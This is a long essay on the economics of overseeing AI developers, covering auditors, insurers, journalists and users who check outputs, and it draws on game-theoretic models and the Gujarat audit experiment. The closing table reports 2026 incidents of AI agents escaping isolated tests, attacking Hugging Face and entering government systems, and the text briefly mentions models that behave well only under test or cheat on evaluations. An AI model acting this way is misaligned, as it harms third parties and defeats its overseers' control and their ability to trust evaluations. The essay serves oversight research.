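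Fining negligent auditors is cheaper. If a negligent auditor also pays a fine of K when the government catches it, the condition becomes m(g + K) > 1. With a payment g of 1.2 and a discovery rate m of 0.1, a fine above 8.8 is enough. But auditors might refuse to take part, because even a good auditor in the model misses 40 per cent of unsafe developers, and few businesses want to risk ruin over an honest failure.

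A government can discover some auditing failures by recording accidents after a model's release. This works for frequent and visible harm, such as bad medical advice, but works badly for a rare catastrophe, because an auditor could neglect the danger for years before anything happened. To discover such neglect in time, the government has to examine some developers itself, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to buy. Bova and colleagues accept this, and describe private auditing and government regulation as complements rather than substitutes. Hadfield and Clark likewise write that a regulatory market can't make up for a lack of political will, and that governments would still need technical experts and robust funding.

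### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required polluting factories to undergo an environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

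The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them moved to a new system and the rest kept the old one. The researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
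- Independent technical teams returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pollution varied among them).

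Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the factories the researchers had assigned them to. This suggests that their incentives caused the false reports, so stricter rules about auditors' character or qualifications would have achieved little.

The accuracy bonus avoids the weakness of a bounty because an auditor can earn it at a clean factory as well as a dirty one. The repeated measurements resemble the vigilant payment, since they expose an auditor who misses a violation. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because most of them were introduced together. The drop in pollution also depended on the state regulator, which could shut down the worst polluters, and those factories made most of the cuts. Honest reports might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had lacked enforcement powers.

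AI audits are harder to verify than pollution audits. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two honest auditors could get very different results for the same AI model if they treated its cheating differently, as METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show. But random assignment and central payment don't depend on precise measurement, and would be easy to copy with only four developers and a few competent auditors.

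### The first audit law

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Its law, Senate Bill 315, applies the requirement to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). Cooley, a law firm, says the law may mark a move from having developers disclose their practices to having those practices verified. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm.

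The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Each year, an auditor checks the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can let others test a model early without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

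These are improvements on voluntary testing, but the law leaves the central problem of Gujarat's old system in place, because the developer hires and pays its own auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the fee can't depend on the audit's result and that the two companies can have no other financial ties. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribe, but an auditor who wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. With so few developers to audit, losing one could seriously hurt the auditor's business.

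No one routinely checks the auditor's work, either. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must also keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly lets any state body see an unredacted copy. Illinois would struggle to recover a payment from a negligent auditor, or fine one, without reading its report.

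The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI evaluators don't yet have such standards, so an auditor can defend almost any reasonable-looking method. And a compliance audit may establish only that a developer followed its own safety plan, which could be a poor one.

Illinois could fix much of this without hiring many evaluators. It could assign auditors from an approved list, collect the fees in a common fund, and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the work. If the audits cost as much as the oversight estimated above, the repeat work would add $0.6 million to $6.8 million a year per developer.

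### Other bills and pledges

As drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 came close to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers could choose whether to seek a certificate. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient body, since a certificate from any approved body would offer the same protection.

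AB 1405, also from 2025, would make AI auditors register with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. It wouldn't require anyone to be audited. The reports might help the state notice bad auditors, but the people most likely to know about a lenient audit are the auditor and the client, who have little reason to report it.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company could legally replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to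 do the same.

Embedded evaluators, like METR's researcher at Anthropic, have better access than most auditors, but only while the developer wants them there.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | No routine check |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | A central pool | Independent teams, on a random sample |
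| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No routine check; the public sees a summary |
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | The developer, from approved bodies | Probably the developer | The attorney general, who approves the bodies |
| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Depends on the law that requires the audit | Depends on that law | A state agency, through registration and complaints |
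| White House accord | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | Nobody with legal power |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by invitation | No common rule; METR takes no payment for evaluations | Nobody with legal power |

None of the AI arrangements combines independent selection of auditors, independent payment and repeat checks. The Gujarat results don't prove that AI developers' auditors will be as dishonest as the factories' auditors, who probably had less public reputation to lose. But relying on reputation alone would be unwise when those three safeguards have worked in Gujarat and were cheap.

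### What an insurer has to lose

Insurers have a motive that auditors lack, because they have to pay when a client they judged safe causes an accident. An insurer can refuse to cover a careless developer, charge it more, or require particular safeguards.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, since someone else pays for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research.

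Insurance can help most when something already makes companies too careless. The standard case is a company that could never pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $500 billion. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year, so it is clearly worth buying. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by just $250 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

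If the developer had to insure the full $500 billion at a fair price, the $1 billion safeguard would be worth buying because it would cut the premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. With only $10 billion of cover on top of the developer's own assets, the safeguard would save the developer about $300 million, less than it costs. The cover would have to exceed $150 billion before the safeguard paid for itself.

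The premium also has to reflect the safeguard, so the insurer must find out whether it exists and works. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the insurer stands to lose. If thorough inspection cut the annual chance of a claim by half a percentage point, it would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year on a $1 billion policy. This would cover the low estimate of $3.1 million for overseeing a leading developer, but not the high estimate of $33.9 million, which would require a policy of about $6.8 billion.

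### Does frontier AI suit insurers?

Trout gives several reasons why insurance could improve safety at the leading AI developers. They are racing for market share, and many have optimistic founders who may underestimate rare disasters. Each developer also pays the full cost of its safety research, while its rivals share the benefits. Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers, because those people can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

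Insurers might not realise this potential. According to Trout, that depends on the kind of company, risk and insurer involved, and on the structure of the insurance market. Most of these factors make frontier AI a difficult case. Motor insurers can set prices using data from millions of similar accidents, whereas an AI insurer would have a handful of clients, few past disasters to learn from and models that change every few months. One flaw in a popular model could also cause thousands of claims at once. Insurers that compete for clients may charge too little for such risks or, as critics in Trout's survey found in other industries, accept box-ticking instead of safety.

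Insurers are also unlikely to offer the most important policies on their own. They typically exclude the catastrophic risks that concern Trout, who concludes that governments would have to make developers buy cover for them. Trout prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophic cover, because a broad one with low limits would lead insurers to spend their effort on routine claims. A single specialised insurer would cover a few major developers. Ideally, it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses to insure itself.

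Trout's single insurer is almost the opposite of Hadfield and Clark's competing regulators. It makes more sense when there are only four or five clients, because it avoids duplicate testing and developers can't shop around for a more lenient insurer. In a mutual, each developer also helps pay for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. But a government would have to check that the developers, who own their inspector, don't agree to go easy on one another or set conditions that new rivals can't meet.

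Insurance also depends on liability law. An insurer cares about harm only if a court would make its client pay for it, so harm to victims who can't prove which company's model was responsible doesn't affect the premium. Trout favours rules that hold the developer liable whether or not it was negligent, which would give the insurer more reason to inspect. SB 813's presumption of reasonable care would give the insurer less reason to do so.

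Even under strict liability, an insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. If a policy covers $20 billion and the developer has $50 billion, each loses as much in a $70 billion disaster as in a $700 billion one, so neither has a financial reason to spend anything on keeping the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one.

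## Can journalists and users do the regulator's work?

Journalists, academics and users can examine an AI developer without a contract or a new law, whereas auditors and insurers have to be hired by the developer, usually because a law requires it. *The stuff we swim in* (Powers, Linnyk and colleagues, 2023) argues that regulation alone can't justify trust in AI and that journalists, academics and users have to supply part of what is missing.

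In the usual account, regulators write rules for developers and certify their systems, and users trust a system because they trust the regulator behind it. Powers and colleagues accept that this works when a technology changes slowly, as with compulsory vehicle inspections. It works less well when people can profit from gaps in the rules faster than officials can close them. In the CumEx affair, a European tax scandal, traders claimed refunds of dividend tax they had never paid, and regulators found the loopholes only after traders were using them. Regulators also have their own goals and must balance conflicting interests, so their rules tend to arrive late and then go too far.

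Powers and colleagues want universities, the public and the commentariat (journalists and other commentators who inform users) to have more influence. They describe much of this in terms from physics, treating culture, knowledge and technology as force fields that act on people, but they don't solve their equations for any actual case. Their examples show that regulation can fail, which few people dispute, but not whether commentators would do any better. Some of the same researchers later built models to study that question.

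### A commentator with a reputation to protect

Balabanova and colleagues add a commentator to the game between a user, a developer and a regulator. The user either follows the commentator's recommendation or never adopts. The commentator can investigate, at a cost of c_I, and be certain to make the right recommendation, or it can guess and be wrong with probability p_w. If the user follows its recommendation, the commentator gains a reputational benefit of b_I for being right and loses c_w for being wrong.

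A commentator that investigates earns b_I − c_I, and one that guesses earns (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w·c_w on average. Investigating therefore pays if

c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w).

The right-hand side is what a commentator risks by guessing. With probability p_w it guesses wrong, in which case it misses the benefit of being right and also incurs a penalty.

The table uses p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, as in the numerical examples of Balabanova and colleagues.

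| Benefit of being right, b_I | Earnings from guessing | From investigating, if c_I = 0.5 | From investigating, if c_I = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 7 |

When an investigation costs 0.5, any positive benefit is enough. When it costs 5, the benefit has to exceed 9, which is more than twice the 4 that a user gains from a safe system. (The 2025 preprint defines p_w in one place as the chance of being right and elsewhere as the chance of being wrong. At 0.5 these are the same, so the slip is harmless here.)

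Commentators who guess well have less reason to investigate. If a guess is wrong only one time in ten, an investigation costing 0.5 is worthwhile only when b_I is above 4. A reviewer who recommends whatever the best-known company sells may be right so often that he or she never investigates.

### Watching developers or watching regulators

Balabanova and colleagues compare two versions of the model. In one, commentators tell users whether the developer is safe. In the other, they tell users whether the regulator is doing its job.

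Suppose first that all commentators investigate developers, all users follow the commentators and all developers build safely. A developer that cuts corners saves the compliance cost, c_P, but the commentator exposes it, the user stays away and it loses its adoption revenue, b_P. Safe building therefore survives if c_P < b_P. No regulator checks developers, because checking costs c_R and users adopt either way. The state is still stable, and the conditions for stability do not include the cost of effective oversight, because safety no longer depends on regulators checking.

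If commentators investigate regulators instead, the model becomes the earlier one of conditional trust, with an added account of where users get their information. The conditions for regulators and developers therefore stay the same.

| Condition | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators keep investigating | c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w) | c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w) |
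| Regulators keep checking | Not needed; they are idle | c_R < b_R |
| Developers keep building safely | c_P < b_P | c_P < u |
| What an unsafe developer loses, with the usual values | 4 | 1.5 |

(In its list of stable states, the preprint describes the state without a working regulator as one with unsafe developers and active regulators. Its table of eigenvalues has the right combination.)

Exposure is the stronger threat here because it takes away all of a developer's revenue, while the fine takes away 1.5. If building safely cost 2, commentators who exposed unsafe developers could still keep developers building safely, but under a regulator watched by commentators, all developers would build unsafely and pay the fine.

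Direct reporting on developers also protects the first users who listen, because they avoid every unsafe system. Users who know only that the regulator is working may still adopt an unsafe system before the regulator punishes its developer. But if unsafe systems do net harm, both versions can get stuck without trust, as before, because commentators get no credit for being right until someone reads them.

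### Where the cost of oversight went

The conditions for safety don't include c_R, but someone still has to do the work it covered. A commentator that always knows whether a developer is safe has done the regulator's job, at a cost of c_I. The earlier estimate of that job's cost was $3.1 million to $33.9 million a year for one leading AI developer. A newspaper would probably need to spend more because it can't demand documents, and few newspapers could afford even the lower amount for one company.

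Balabanova and colleagues use the same range of c_I for both versions, but checking whether a regulator is working should be much cheaper than investigating a developer. A reporter can count the regulator's inspections, read its decisions and interview its former staff without testing an AI model. Suppose it costs 5 to investigate a developer and 0.5 to investigate a regulator, with b_I at 3 and the other values as before. An investigation is then worthwhile if it costs less than 2, so commentators investigate the regulator but not developers, and safety still depends on c_R.

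It is also unclear where b_I would come from. A newspaper that spends a year on an investigation can't stop its rivals from reporting the result the next morning, so it may get only part of the credit and even less of the money. The public would gain far more from the story than the newspaper that paid for it. In the journal version, published online in April 2026 by the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, Balabanova and colleagues still conclude that governance has to manage the incentives and costs of good commentary. Their main recommendation is to make developers and regulators, not only AI systems, more transparent, since this reduces c_I.

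Relying on the press to oversee developers has a further drawback. In this version, the idle regulator collects its full adoption revenue of 4 while journalists do the work. If readers lose interest and the investigations stop, no inspectors are in place to take over.

### What the simulations found

Balabanova and colleagues first simulated commentators who always investigate, alongside 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. When the commentators reported on developers, users came to trust them, developers built safely and regulators did nothing. When the commentators reported on regulators, the results resembled those for conditional trust, and an oversight cost of 5 could prevent the good outcome.

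They then let commentators respond to incentives, with c_I set to 5. When both the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong were low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Users in these runs kept following the commentators because even an unsafe system gave them a small benefit. If recommendations are random and the regulator is idle, a safe developer earns 1.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2, because half of users adopt a system whether or not it is safe and only the safe developer pays for safety.

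The numerical solutions for very large populations support the comparison in the table. The two versions behaved alike except in two cases, both with a low cost of investigation (0.5) and a high cost of oversight (5). These are the cases where the conditions predict a difference, because c_R exceeds b_R.

When language models played the four roles, the commentators usually investigated if b_I was high. When b_I was zero, a larger c_W made them more likely to investigate. In the version where commentators watched developers, regulators always stayed idle and developers were mostly safe, as the theory predicts. In the version where commentators watched regulators, most regulators were still idle, and developers cut corners more than Balabanova and colleagues expected.

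That disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The sample instructions in the preprint give the regulator 4 for adoption and subtract 5 for checking. If the runs about regulators used the same values, regulators did better by not checking, as the theory predicts. In any case, each player chose between "Option A" and "Option B" after reading a list of 16 payoff combinations, which is a reasonable test of arithmetic but gives little evidence of how editors or officials would behave.

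### Readers who stop paying

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with no regulator. Developers build safely or unsafely. Users can always adopt the technology, never adopt it, follow a free media source that is right half the time, or pay for a good source that is right with probability q. The price of the good source covers its investigations.

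In one of their examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The good source costs 0.05 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Here is what users earn on average:

| Share of developers who are safe | Always adopt | Pay for the good source | Follow the free source | Never adopt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.56 | −0.04 | −0.28 | 0 | Never adopt |
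| 50% | −0.20 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0 | Pay |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0 | Pay |
| 95% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0 | Always adopt |

Users gain by paying for information only if between about 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. Below 30 per cent, they do better to avoid AI. Above 88 per cent, there are too few bad systems to justify paying for the information and missing good systems because of its mistakes. Even if the good source were free, users would do better to ignore it once about 95 per cent of developers were safe.

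Developers need enough attentive users to worry about. Suppose a share g of users pay for the good source and everyone else always adopts. Safe building then pays if

g(2q − 1)b_P > c_P.

In the example, b_P is 0.4 and c_P is 0.2, so more than 62.5 per cent of users have to pay for the good source. But those users stop paying once developers are safe enough. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the population cycles. Users of the good source multiply and make developers act safely. Users who adopt everything then replace those users, unsafe developers exploit the adopters, and the good source becomes worth paying for again.

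This is the inspection game with users in the inspector's place. Neither side gains by switching when 88 per cent of developers are safe and 62.5 per cent of users pay for the good source. If that source costs 0.2 instead of 0.05, the safe share falls to 68 per cent. If exposure harms developers more, fewer users have to pay, but the safe share doesn't change. Bigger fines had the same effect when a regulator did the checking.

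When Correia da Fonseca and colleagues set accuracy at 90 per cent, cooperation broke down once good information cost more than about 0.35 or safe building cost more than about 0.25, with the other cost held at 0.1. Both limits are high relative to the 0.4 that each side gains from adoption. As either cost rises, the good source has to be more accurate to sustain cooperation.

Cooperation can also never start, because a population in which nobody adopts and nobody builds safely is stable at any realistic cost. In the example above, a population that began with half its developers building safely went into the cycle, while one that began with 45 per cent collapsed into unsafe development and no adoption. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than 1.1 million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6 per cent collapsed in this way.

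That figure counts every starting mix as equally likely, but a real industry has one starting point, which nobody has measured, so the figure isn't the probability that journalism will fail. The result also depends on how strategies spread. In separate simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, where players sometimes changed strategy at random, populations that started in the bad state regularly escaped it and reached high levels of cooperation. In this model, reporting can evidently keep an industry safe for long periods, but an industry that starts with few safe developers may never reach such a period.

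### Users who check for themselves

Bashir and colleagues leave out the journalist as well, so users have to check developers themselves. They define trust as checking less often, which makes it measurable. An observer can count how often people verify a chatbot's answers but can't easily measure how much they believe them.

Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users adopt without checking, some never adopt, and some check every round and leave after a bad one. Others check only a quarter of the time after three good rounds, and others give up after three bad rounds but occasionally look again. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, a user who checks less after three good rounds checks just under half as often, on average, as one who always checks.

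These users have a lot of power when they deal with a developer repeatedly. Suppose adoption is worth 4 to a developer in each round, safe building costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe building is only 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a careless user, but averages only 0.39 from a watchful user, who leaves after the first round. Safe building therefore earns more if at least just over 11 per cent of users are watchful, whereas the earlier example needed 62.5 per cent of users to pay for news.

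That minority is encouragingly small, but imitation can eliminate it, as in the runs described earlier. Bashir and colleagues find that a population with safe development and wide adoption is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. Outside the model, someone has to detect violations and impose the penalty, which brings back the regulator and its costs.

The results were somewhat better when simulated users learned from their own experience instead of copying one another. In the main set-up, enough of them kept checking occasionally to stop developers from turning unsafe even when a check cost 1, the level at which adoption had collapsed among imitators. At a cost of 2, safe development disappeared, but 56 per cent of developers stayed safe if the learners tried a random strategy one time in ten. So it helps to have a few people who keep checking even when it isn't worth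 the cost to them, and academics and hobbyists who test chatbots for fun may be useful for this reason.

These models support one another less than their number suggests, because Simon Powers and The Anh Han worked on all of them and on *The stuff we swim in*. The models all assume that users lose from unsafe AI, or at least avoid it when they learn about it.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

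In the model of Balabanova and colleagues, commentators can ruin an unsafe developer because their followers always obey a warning. Yet with a risk factor of 0.2, an unsafe system is still worth 0.8 to a user, who gets nothing by heeding the warning. The model doesn't include users who ignore commentators and adopt anyway. If it did, those users would do better than followers after a warning and just as well when developers were safe.

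People heed warnings about products that might hurt them, but they have less reason to when the victim is someone else. The same is true of conditional trust. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only harm to the immediate user and leaves out harms such as plagiarism, biased decisions about minorities and political polarisation.

Financial markets provide some evidence of how much this matters. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines the share prices of companies punished by British financial regulators. Britain suited the study because regulators there disclosed each penalty in a single public announcement with full details. The companies' reputational losses, measured as the fall in market value beyond the fine itself, were nearly nine times the size of their fines.

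But companies suffered these losses only when they had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. In the 2011 working paper, Armour and colleagues reported that the announcement of a fine for harming third parties, if anything, raised the company's share price slightly.

Studies of pollution found a similar result. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. Their customers and investors added little punishment of their own. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result, and also found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent data.

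None of this is about AI, and a developer whose business customers worry about their own image may have more to lose from a damaged reputation than a bank or a chemical company. Still, it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that reputation can replace a regulator, because many of the worst possible harms from AI would fall on people who had never used the system. It follows that fines should be heaviest where reputation deters least. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that regulatory penalties should be much greater when a company has harmed third parties than when it has harmed its own customers or investors.

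### Users who can't leave

Users who have no choice about using AI weaken the threat of exposure, just as they weakened conditional trust. If only a share h of users are willing and able to leave, exposure costs an unsafe developer h·b_P, and the condition for safe building becomes c_P < h·b_P. With the usual values of c_P = 0.5 and b_P = 4, more than one user in eight must leave, so even a small boycott can deter a developer with a lot of revenue at stake. If safe building costs 2, more than half must leave. If nobody leaves, because the users are captive or the harm falls on others, reporting has no direct effect on the developer, however accurate it is.

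A fine doesn't depend on h, but it does require a regulator willing to check. Reporting may still work indirectly, by embarrassing a minister or prompting a lawsuit, but then a government or a court has to act on it.

### What reporters can't see

The press has forced developers to make changes before. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues describe three cases:

- In May 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. A post about it went viral, newspapers picked it up and Google improved the feature.
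- The *Guardian* reported in 2019 that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings from its voice assistant, Siri. Apple apologised and began asking users for permission.
- In 2024 *Vox* revealed contract terms that stopped departing employees of OpenAI from criticising the company. OpenAI removed them.

Anyone could find the advice about glue by running a search. Outsiders couldn't have found the Siri recordings or the OpenAI contracts by using the companies' products, and *Vox* relied on leaked documents. In all three cases, readers could understand the problem as soon as it became public. A dangerous ability that appears once in 100,000 runs, or a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, is much harder to find and to explain. An outsider may need training records, internal test results and access to the model itself, and only a law can force a developer to provide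 them.

Poor access makes a source less accurate, and accuracy matters a great deal in the media-only model. The table uses the values from the earlier example, changing only how often the good source is right.

| Accuracy of the good source | Users gain by paying if the share of safe developers is | Highest safety cost at which developers build safely, if every user pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30–88% | 0.32 |
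| 75% | 50–79% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 66–67% | 0.08 |

Users should almost never pay for a source that is right 60 per cent of the time, even though it is better than a coin toss. Developers wouldn't fear it much either. If building safely costs 0.2, as in the example, a source that is right 75 per cent of the time can't make safe building profitable, even if every user pays for the source.

### Commentators with interests of their own

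Powers and colleagues hope that journalists and academics will be independent and incorruptible, but they explain why this is getting harder. Technology companies own the platforms where much public debate takes place, and industry does a growing share of basic AI research. Few universities could afford the $100 million it cost to train GPT-4.

A commentator's accuracy may also depend on its bias. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues propose a later model in which an outlet starts out trusting or distrusting every developer and changes its mind only if it investigates and finds the truth. They note that biased media might be more profitable. A loyal audience that enjoys stories about dangerous AI or brilliant founders may not reward an outlet for finding out that the facts are less dramatic.

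Even an unbiased commentator needs readers who eventually learn whether it was right. Suppose they discover only a share m of its mistakes and give it credit for the rest. Investigating then pays if

c_I < m·p_w(b_I + c_w).

If readers discover one mistake in ten, an investigation that costs 0.5 needs a benefit above 9, the same threshold as one that costs 5 when readers discover every mistake. If the investigation costs 5 and readers discover only one mistake in ten, the benefit must exceed 99. A restaurant critic's readers will soon taste the food for themselves, but someone who wrongly declares an AI model safe from a once-in-a-decade disaster can go years without losing subscribers over it.

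Developers can make matters worse by rewarding commentators who don't investigate closely, for instance with advertising or early access to new products. Such rewards have the same effect as an increase in c_I. A developer with billions in revenue could easily offer a reviewer more than the reviewer's readers do.

### Giving outsiders a seat

Few supporters of outside watchdogs want to abolish the regulator, and these problems are good reasons not to. Powers and colleagues say that strengthening other parts of society would let regulation have its intended effect. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues write that enforcement, mainly by governments, is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances. A regulator can inspect a developer's files and fine it for harming strangers but may lack the motive, while a campaign group or newspaper may have plenty of motive but neither of those powers.

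Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine them in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They start by noting that a regulator and a company often do best by cooperating, because the company fixes problems without a fight and the regulator saves the cost of prosecuting it. But officials who meet the same managers year after year may begin to overlook violations, and the public can't easily tell cooperation from capture.

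Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore add a public-interest group as a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. The law would give the group three rights:

1. It could see all the information that the regulator has.
2. It could take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company.
3. It could sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

A company that wanted lenient treatment would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. The group would share the regulator's access, so it wouldn't have to rely on leaks. It could also go to court itself, so its influence wouldn't depend on whether customers cared about the victims or could leave.

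In the inspection game, such a group can change the regulator's payoff from doing nothing. Suppose it challenges an idle regulator with probability g, and each challenge lowers the regulator's payoff by L through legal fees and embarrassment. Checking is then worthwhile even in a perfectly safe industry if g·L > c_R, where c_R is the cost of oversight. If c_R is 0.5 and L is 2, the group has to challenge an idle regulator more than a quarter of the time. This works much like conditional trust, but it takes a few persistent lawyers rather than a large share of users. Challenges don't help if the regulator lacks the money to check. If c_R is 5 and L is 2, they leave it with less money and still don't make checking worthwhile.

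The group could also be captured, or could be so hostile to the company that it blocks sensible agreements. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the position open to challenge, so that a rival group can replace one that has become too comfortable. This safeguard is weaker in AI than in, say, workplace safety, where unions have members in the factories who know the machines. Few independent groups can judge an evaluation of a leading model, and some of the best, such as METR, currently depend on developers for access. A statutory right to information would reduce that dependence, but someone would still have to pay for the group's experts.

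Secrecy is the other difficulty. An AI regulator's files might contain material worth stealing, such as details of a developer's security or test results that would help someone build a weapon. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A government could vet a few people from each group and let them read the most dangerous material on the regulator's premises, while the rest of the group saw a summary.

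One or two vetted groups could be allowed to read the replies that OpenAI and Anthropic sent the EU's AI Office about their escaped agents, and to challenge in court a decision by the office to drop the matter. The office would still need its own inspectors to check whether the replies were true.

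## Who actually detects misconduct?

A regulator can search for violations itself or wait until someone complains. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a study of how the US Congress oversees federal agencies, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared the first method to a police patrol and the second to a fire alarm. On patrol, Congress examines some of an agency's decisions and bears the cost of every search, including the many that find nothing wrong. With a fire alarm, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice violations and complain, then investigates their complaints. The people who complain then bear most of the cost of searching.

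McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians sensibly prefer alarms, and that critics had mistaken this preference for neglect. Legal and political scholars have largely adopted the distinction, according to the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication*. Alarms can mislead, though, especially if people lose nothing by raising false ones. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) asked what legislators can learn from either method.

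### How alarms change the inspection game

In the inspection game, regulators stop checking once most developers are safe, because their checks catch too few unsafe ones, though alarms can change this. With the earlier values, each check lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5 and each catch raises it by 1.5. If one developer in ten is unsafe, a random check therefore brings in only 0.15 on average, which is less than the 0.5 it takes away.

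Suppose outsiders complain about half of unsafe developers and, by mistake, about one safe developer in twenty. If 100 of 1,000 developers are unsafe, outsiders will complain about 50 of them and 45 of the 900 safe ones. A developer that attracts a complaint therefore has a 53 per cent chance of being unsafe, and checking it brings in 0.79 on average. If regulators check only after complaints, neither side gains by changing its strategy when about 5 per cent of developers are unsafe, compared with 33 per cent when regulators receive no complaints.

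But outsiders have to notice enough of the violations. As before, a developer builds safely only if its chance of being caught is above one third. If outsiders notice only a fifth of violations, a regulator that follows up every complaint still deters nobody. It could raise the chance to one third by also checking 17 per cent of the developers that nobody has complained about, which is half the rate it would need if there were no complaints at all.

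### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the main incidents of 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their developers allowed, along with one relevant test result.

| Case | Who noticed first | How it became public | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet from tests meant to be isolated, from May | Staff at OpenAI, in late May | OpenAI's reports in August | No separate action known |
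| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September | A government review, then plans for a regulator |
| OpenAI's agents probe three other Australian public bodies, June | OpenAI, in the same search of its records | OpenAI's statements in September | No separate action known |
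| Anthropic's agents attack other organisations during tests | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic's own disclosure | The EU's AI Office questioned Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol can sustain long cyber operations | Britain's AI Security Institute, in tests | Published test results | None known; the institute has no power to act |

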